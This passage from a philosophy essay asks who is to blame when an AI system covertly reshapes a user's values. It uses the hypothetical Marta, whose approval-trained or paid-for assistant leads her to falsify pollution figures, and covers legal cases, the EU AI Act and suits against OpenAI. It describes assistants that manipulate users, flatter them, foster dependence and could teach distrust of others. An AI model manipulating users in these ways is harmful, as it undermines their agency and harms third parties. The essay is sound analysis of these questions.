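In the case of the directed assistant, Marta resembles Professor Plum in that someone else shaped her values for their own purposes without her knowledge, and she can still deliberate, resist her desires and respond to reasons. She is closest to the Plum whose community trained him to be selfish, except that she was an adult when the shaping began.

Marta is less like the Plum whose neuroscientists press a button, because the assistant can only influence her through conversation. She has to understand what it tells her, and she can disagree. Even Buckareff, who thinks direct manipulation destroys intentional agency, should accept that Marta acts intentionally, because nothing interferes directly with the process that leads to her decision. The lack of direct interference also makes her case a weaker starting point for an argument like Pereboom's, since readers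 are less likely to be confident that she deserves no blame.

The supporter also can't guarantee the result, but this alone doesn't restore Marta's responsibility. De Marco and Cyr describe Paru, a kind woman whom manipulators give a killer's values. The past and the laws of nature don't determine what happens next. She could kill one neighbour, kill his twin or fall unconscious. She kills the first, and many people would still excuse her. But Paru could not have decided to spare both neighbours, whereas Marta could have decided to report the true figures.

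She can also stop using the assistant, whereas Plum can't stop the neuroscientists' signals. Leaving may be harder than it sounds if she has become attached to it, but wanting to stay is different from being unable to leave. She also still has colleagues, relatives and newspapers that might influence her differently. Yaffe imagines a man whose captor confines him to a dark room from an early age and conditions him to be docile, and says that "fewer lives are available" to a person in that position. Marta's situation is very different from his at first, but it would become more like his if the assistant also taught her to distrust everyone who might have told her that she had changed.

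## Whether responsibility moves to the AI or its makers

If a covert assistant changed Marta's values, she seems to deserve less blame than usual for the false pollution figures. Many people would add that the rest of the blame now falls on the rich supporter who paid for the change, or on the company, or perhaps on the assistant. This combines three claims that are easy to run together:

- *Reduction.* Marta is less to blame than she would otherwise have been.
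- *Addition.* Someone else is to blame as well.
- *Transfer.* Someone else is more to blame *because* Marta is less to blame.

### Shared blame and transferred blame

Reduction can happen without the other two. If Natalie isn't to blame for the killing she committed after the storm changed her, nobody else is to blame for it either. Addition can also happen by itself. A fellow campaigner who drives Marta to the laboratory, knowing what she plans to do there, shares the blame without reducing Marta's.

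Even when reduction and addition are both true, responsibility may not have transferred. Suppose a colleague warns Marta that she has changed, and she ignores him, which makes her more to blame. The supporter still paid the same money for the same purpose, so it would be odd if a remark by someone he has never met made him less guilty.

Frankfurt distinguishes full responsibility from sole responsibility in a note to his 1971 paper. In his example, two people, unaware of each other, flick separate switches at the same moment, and either switch alone would have turned on the light. Frankfurt thinks each person is fully responsible for the light's going on, though neither is solely responsible. He says the same may be true of a willing addict and someone who deliberately made him an addict.

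The switches are an imperfect comparison because neither person influences the other. *Manipulation Arguments and the Moral Standing to Blame* (King 2015) uses a case with influence, in which Iago tricks Othello into believing that Desdemona has been unfaithful, and Othello kills her. King thinks Iago's part in the murder need not reduce Othello's guilt, since responsibility for wrongdoing is "not a zero-sum affair". The example shows that we can blame a manipulator heavily without blaming his victim any less. But Iago changes what Othello believes rather than what he values, so the example doesn't settle whether Marta has an excuse.

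Some experiments, however, treat blame as a fixed total. In the study by Cheung and colleagues, the blame scores for Adam, who ordered an attack, and Ben, who carried it out, had to add up to 100, so every extra point for Adam took one from Ben. Someone who thinks both men are fully to blame has to give each 50, as does someone who thinks each is only half to blame, so the answers can't show whether people think blame moves from one man to the other. Phillips and Shaw's experiments are more useful here because participants rated each party separately. They blamed the manipulated person less, but their ratings of how wrongly the manipulator had acted didn't explain the reduction.

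Compensation is zero-sum. If forty workers are owed a month's wages, each pound the supporter pays them reduces what Marta owes by a pound. Perhaps this is why people are tempted to think of blame as a fixed amount to be divided.

### What follows if the manipulation argument succeeds

The manipulation argument concludes that nobody in a deterministic world deserves blame in the basic sense. If that's right, the neuroscientists who press the button to make Plum kill White don't deserve blame either, because factors beyond their control determined their decision too. Plum's basic-desert responsibility therefore can't have moved to them. The same goes for Marta's supporter and for the engineers who built her assistant.

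The manipulation argument is harder to accept than it first seems, because if it excuses Plum, it also excuses the neuroscientists who manipulated him. Many readers who think Plum is innocent presumably also think the neuroscientists are guilty, and are about as sure of one as of the other. But the neuroscientists are ordinary people in a deterministic world who meet the compatibilist conditions, and according to the no-difference premise, nothing relevant separates Plum from such people. Anyone who wants to excuse Plum and blame the neuroscientists has to reject that premise. Pereboom can accept that the manipulators are not blameworthy and still support fining the company and forcing it to retrain the assistant, because those measures protect people.

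A libertarian could imagine a world in which the supporter's choice was undetermined but Marta's later actions were determined. The supporter might then deserve blame that Marta doesn't. But this relevant difference between them couldn't exist in a fully deterministic world, so it can't justify blaming the makers of an AI there.

So responsibility shifts only if there is a difference of the kind that soft-line replies propose. Deery and Nahmias come closest to providing one. On their account an act normally has only one source, so if the supporter's wish is the source of the false figures, Marta's own psychology isn't.

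The source of an act may not deserve blame for it. On this account, Plum's self-correcting machine was the source of White's murder, but blaming the machine would make no sense. If Marta's assistant is that sort of machine and nobody intended what it did, the source of the act could be the assistant rather than Marta, even though the assistant can't be responsible for anything.

On theories based on bypassing, Marta is less to blame because her judgment was bypassed. The supporter's blame depends separately on what he did and knew, so no blame moves from her to him.

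### Responsibility gaps

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody may be responsible for what the machine does. People ordinarily hold a machine's maker or operator responsible, but this is fair only if that person could predict and control its behaviour, and with a learning machine nobody may be able to. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon commits a war crime, Sparrow thought it might be unfair to blame the programmer or the commanding officer, and pointless to blame the weapon, because nothing done to it would count as punishment.

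John Danaher described a "retribution gap" in 2016, in which people will look for someone who deserves to suffer for harm a robot has caused and may find nobody suitable. This version of the gap is the closest to basic desert. Daniel Tigard replied in 2021 that technology creates no such gap, because the ways people hold one another responsible are varied and flexible enough to handle such cases.

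Whether there is a gap in Marta's case depends partly on whether the assistant can be responsible. List would decide whether an AI system has free will by asking whether the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent that chooses among alternatives and controls what it does. The system needn't be unpredictable or use algorithms that involve chance. An assistant that kept changing tactics until Marta became more loyal might well have free will by this test.

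Blame requires more than this. For Fischer and Ravizza, the assistant would have to recognise moral reasons in an understandable pattern and act on them at least sometimes. One could test this by telling it that Marta's figures protect a town's drinking water. If it went on praising people who lie for a good cause, that would suggest it lacks this capacity. If it stopped, and also stopped in other cases where lying would do serious harm, it would show at least some of the capacity. Fischer and Ravizza also require an agent to see itself as a fair target for blame, and it is unclear what would count as an AI doing this rather than just producing sentences about it.

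Sparrow's point about punishment raises a further difficulty for blaming the assistant. Someone who deserves blame in the basic sense deserves something unwelcome, such as guilt or other people's resentment. If nothing is unwelcome to the assistant, it is hard to see how it could deserve blame. Nobody knows whether anything is unwelcome to present AI systems.

Even if the assistant met every compatibilist condition for responsibility, it would still owe its values to its developers, who chose its training. In this respect it is more like Ernie than Sally, because it had no earlier values for anyone to erase. A hard-liner can hold it responsible anyway, as Frankfurt would. But a soft-liner who excuses people because others designed them to act as they do will probably have to excuse the assistant too. So if blame shifts away from Marta because someone engineered her values, it is unlikely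 to shift to the assistant.

### Developers and operators

The people involved could have intended the change in Marta, foreseen it, or failed to consider it. The supporter intended it. If the company knew what he was paying for, it is a willing accomplice, and there is no gap in responsibility.

Cases where someone foresees harm but doesn't intend it are more complicated. In King's example, Franklin lends Lucy a rifle and she shoots someone with it. Franklin may have done nothing wrong if Lucy lied about why she wanted it. But if he had every reason to expect that she would misuse it, he is implicated in the shooting even though he didn't want it to happen. If the company's own tests showed that long use made campaigners more willing to lie, and it released the assistant anyway, it would be in a worse position than Franklin in the second case, because a rifle doesn't make its borrower want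 to shoot anyone.

The developers of the approval-trained assistant may never have considered what it would do to people like Marta. Matthias's argument seems to apply best here, because they couldn't have predicted that a particular woman would falsify a set of readings. But blame for carelessness doesn't require that much foresight. A bartender who keeps serving a drunk customer with car keys in his hand is to blame for the risk, even without being able to predict whom the customer will hit.

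The developers' blame depends on which risks they should have known about. Williams and Carroll's experiments with simulated users were a published warning, and a company that has since trained a model on ratings without checking for manipulation has ignored it. The company has had much less warning about changes to values, because no experiment has shown that training a model this way produces a lasting change in what people care about. It may therefore be to blame for carelessly releasing a manipulative product, but hardly for the false figures in particular.

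A large company also divides its work. One team may have decided to train on ratings, another may have noticed that campaigners were becoming more zealous, and a manager who knew about neither may have cancelled a study of long-term users. Perhaps none of them knew enough to deserve much blame. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands, which is older than AI. List and Philip Pettit have argued that a company can itself be responsible as a group if it can form judgments about what is right and act on them. On their view, a company that could have combined its teams' knowledge but didn't would be to blame, even if no employee was seriously at fault. That would close some apparent gaps in responsibility without blaming the assistant.

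### Who may reproach Marta

Even if Marta deserves blame, some people may lack the standing to blame her, just as a father who takes drugs may be badly placed to reproach his son for taking them.

Todd's *Manipulation and Moral Standing* (2012) argues against compatibilism with a case in which God scripts a universe where Ernie commits murder. Todd has to rule out the reply that Ernie is guilty and God merely lacks standing to blame him. According to King, Todd answers that a person who is involved in someone's wrongdoing loses standing to blame them only if the involvement was itself wrong or reduced the wrongdoer's free will. Todd's God does no wrong, because the script produces the best possible world. Compatibilists also have to say that Ernie is free, so they cannot explain why God would lack standing to blame him.

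King rejects this restriction with an example. Linus is trying to lose weight, and Charlie, who knows this, takes him to a restaurant next door to a superb ice cream shop. Linus gives in. Charlie may have done nothing wrong, and his invitation doesn't take away Linus's free will, but he is in no position to scold Linus. If knowingly helping to bring about a failure is enough to deprive Charlie of the standing to blame, it is enough to deprive God of it too, and we don't need incompatibilism to explain either case.

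He adds a dilemma about the script. If the world could have been as good without the murder, God did wrong by including it, and on Todd's own principle that wrong could explain God's loss of standing. If the murder was necessary for the greater good, God wanted Ernie to do exactly what he did and can hardly complain about it.

The dilemma depends on the idea of a perfect script, so it hardly applies to rich supporters and software companies. Charlie's case applies to them much better. The supporter has no standing to reproach Marta for lying, and neither does a company that foresaw what its assistant would do and now complains that she misused its product. If the company was as innocent as the Franklin whom Lucy deceived, it keeps its standing. In every version, the forty workers can still blame Marta. A loss of standing affects who may complain, so neither Marta nor the company is cleared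 by what the other did.

### The Patricia Hearst trial

Some defendants have told courts that somebody else had changed their values. The best known is Patricia Hearst, a nineteen-year-old newspaper heiress, whose case Ferzan describes in *Patty Hearst Reconsidered* (2018). In February 1974, members of a small revolutionary group, the Symbionese Liberation Army, kidnapped Hearst and kept her blindfolded in a closet. About two months later she announced that she had joined them under the name Tania, and in April she took part in an armed bank robbery. The police caught her in September 1975.

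Hearst's lawyers argued duress, which excuses a crime committed because of a threat that someone of reasonable firmness couldn't have resisted. They also presented evidence of brainwashing, and Judge Carter's 1976 order in *United States v. Hearst* allowed psychiatrists to testify about her state of mind. The jury convicted her, and she received a seven-year prison sentence. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in *United States v. Hearst* (1977). It held that the jury could consider an incident a month after the robbery, when Hearst fired an automatic rifle while waiting outside a shop to help one of her companions escape. The incident suggested that she was with the group willingly. President Jimmy Carter later commuted her sentence, and Bill Clinton pardoned her in 2001.

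Hearst testified that she had been an unwilling captive throughout and had obeyed because she feared for her life. On that account her values never changed, so the verdict shouldn't be treated as a ruling on people like Sally, whose values psychologists replaced. The brainwashing evidence conflicted with Hearst's testimony, because a woman who had really become a revolutionary wouldn't have needed a threat to make her rob a bank. The more thoroughly a captor changes someone's values, the worse the duress defence fits. It is also uncertain whether Hearst was brainwashed. Ferzan reports that Jeffrey Toobin, who wrote a history of the case, thinks the group reasoned with her instead.

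*Losing Your Head in the Washer* (Emory, 2010) argues that brainwashing belongs under the insanity defense instead. Lawyers for Lee Boyd Malvo, a teenager who took part in the 2002 Washington sniper shootings, tried that defense. They said an older man, John Muhammad, had isolated him, controlled his food and sleep, and trained him to kill. The prosecution answered that Malvo had been suicidal, which suggested he knew the killings were wrong, and the jury convicted him. Courts convicted Muhammad too, so his influence over Malvo didn't move Malvo's guilt to him.

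Neither defence would fit Marta, because nobody threatened her and she knew that falsifying the figures was wrong. In 2004, a federal appeal court considered the case of a son who said that his father had brainwashed him into murder. Emory reports that the court doubted that the law recognises brainwashing as a separate defence.

### Delgado's proposed defence

The legal scholar Richard Delgado proposed such a defence in *Ascription of Criminal States of Mind* (1978). Most serious crimes require mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as an intention to steal. Delgado argued that a captor can implant that state of mind in a victim, who then acts intentionally but shouldn't be criminally liable, because the intention isn't really her own. Ferzan calls this idea "transferred mens rea", and it is the closest thing in this debate to a legal rule that moves guilt from one person to another.

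In a reply published the following year, Joshua Dressler argued that Delgado's defence would excuse both too many people and too few. If someone indoctrinates a man into caring passionately about the environment and he then murders polluters, Dressler thought the indoctrination shouldn't excuse him. Yet the defence covered only people whom others had coercively indoctrinated, even though poverty and childhood abuse can shape a person's desires as powerfully as a captor can. Dressler's underlying point was that the law can't excuse people just because something caused their actions, since it would then have to excuse everyone.

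Delgado's defence, like the soft-line reply, must therefore explain why this kind of cause is different. Ferzan presses the point by comparing Hearst with Angela DeAngelis, another member of the group. DeAngelis had been a head cheerleader in New Jersey and became a revolutionary through college, street theatre and new friends. The defence has to show why her beliefs were more her own than Hearst's.

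A historicist has an answer, at least if Hearst really was brainwashed. DeAngelis could assess each influence as she met it and walk away, while Hearst was locked in a closet. Michael S. Moore, a philosopher of law, has similarly suggested that Hearst deserved a defence because she had no fair chance to fit her new beliefs into her character or reject them. But this is a difference of degree, and a criminal court has to convict or acquit. A reduced sentence suits such cases better, and Ferzan notes that Dressler himself was sympathetic to partial mitigation.

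None of this would help Marta much. Delgado wrote about coercion, but Marta's assistant only talked to her. On Moore's test, she had two years to consider her growing loyalty, although the assistant was working against her all that time. A lenient judge might take its influence into account when sentencing her.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union regulates the manipulator instead of excusing the victim. Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans certain AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban covers a system only if all of the following are true:

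- The technique has the aim *or the effect* of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

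Because the ban includes the words "or the effect", the company behind the approval-trained assistant can't escape it just by saying that it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour. The word "purposefully", however, suggests that some intent is required. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission reduced this tension by accepting that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training, including training on human feedback, without its provider intending this.

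The ban seems to fit Marta's case fairly well. She made a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, and forty people lost a month's wages, though lawyers could argue about whether that harm is significant enough. The ban fits Ana's case badly. Her assistant left her caring less about her brother, but there may be no single decision that it changed, and a court might not regard a cooler relationship between siblings as significant harm. The Act covers distorted decisions, and someone whose values have slowly changed may make well-informed decisions that serve her new values. It also doesn't settle whether a manipulated user is less responsible for what she does.

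### The suits against OpenAI

In the United States, similar complaints have reached the courts mainly as consumer protection cases. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states mainly accuse the company of claiming without basis that its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Private plaintiffs filed five more suits the same week, and Florida had already sued in June.

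One part of the states' case comes close to alleging covert value shaping. The states argue that OpenAI was trying to manipulate people and make them dependent, and they cite as evidence that some of its models flatter users and imitate human emotion. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states claim that OpenAI first designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and then abused that trust, for instance by reinforcing their delusions.

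The eight suits have not yet produced findings on whether these allegations are true. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into the product and will add more safeguards, but that no system can be perfect. Even if the states proved everything Bernard and Hendrix describe, they would have shown deception, dependence and physical harm, but not that ChatGPT gave anyone lasting new values.

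The states also don't need to show that any user was less responsible for what he did. A company can be liable for misleading the public about safety whether its customers are innocent or guilty. The same reasoning applies to violent crime. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) describes an investigation of OpenAI in connection with a shooting in April 2025. Officials extended it to a separate homicide at the University of South Florida after learning that the accused killer there had also used ChatGPT. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT gave only factual answers available from public sources and encouraged nothing illegal. Even if the officials were right about OpenAI, that would not give the accused killer a defence.
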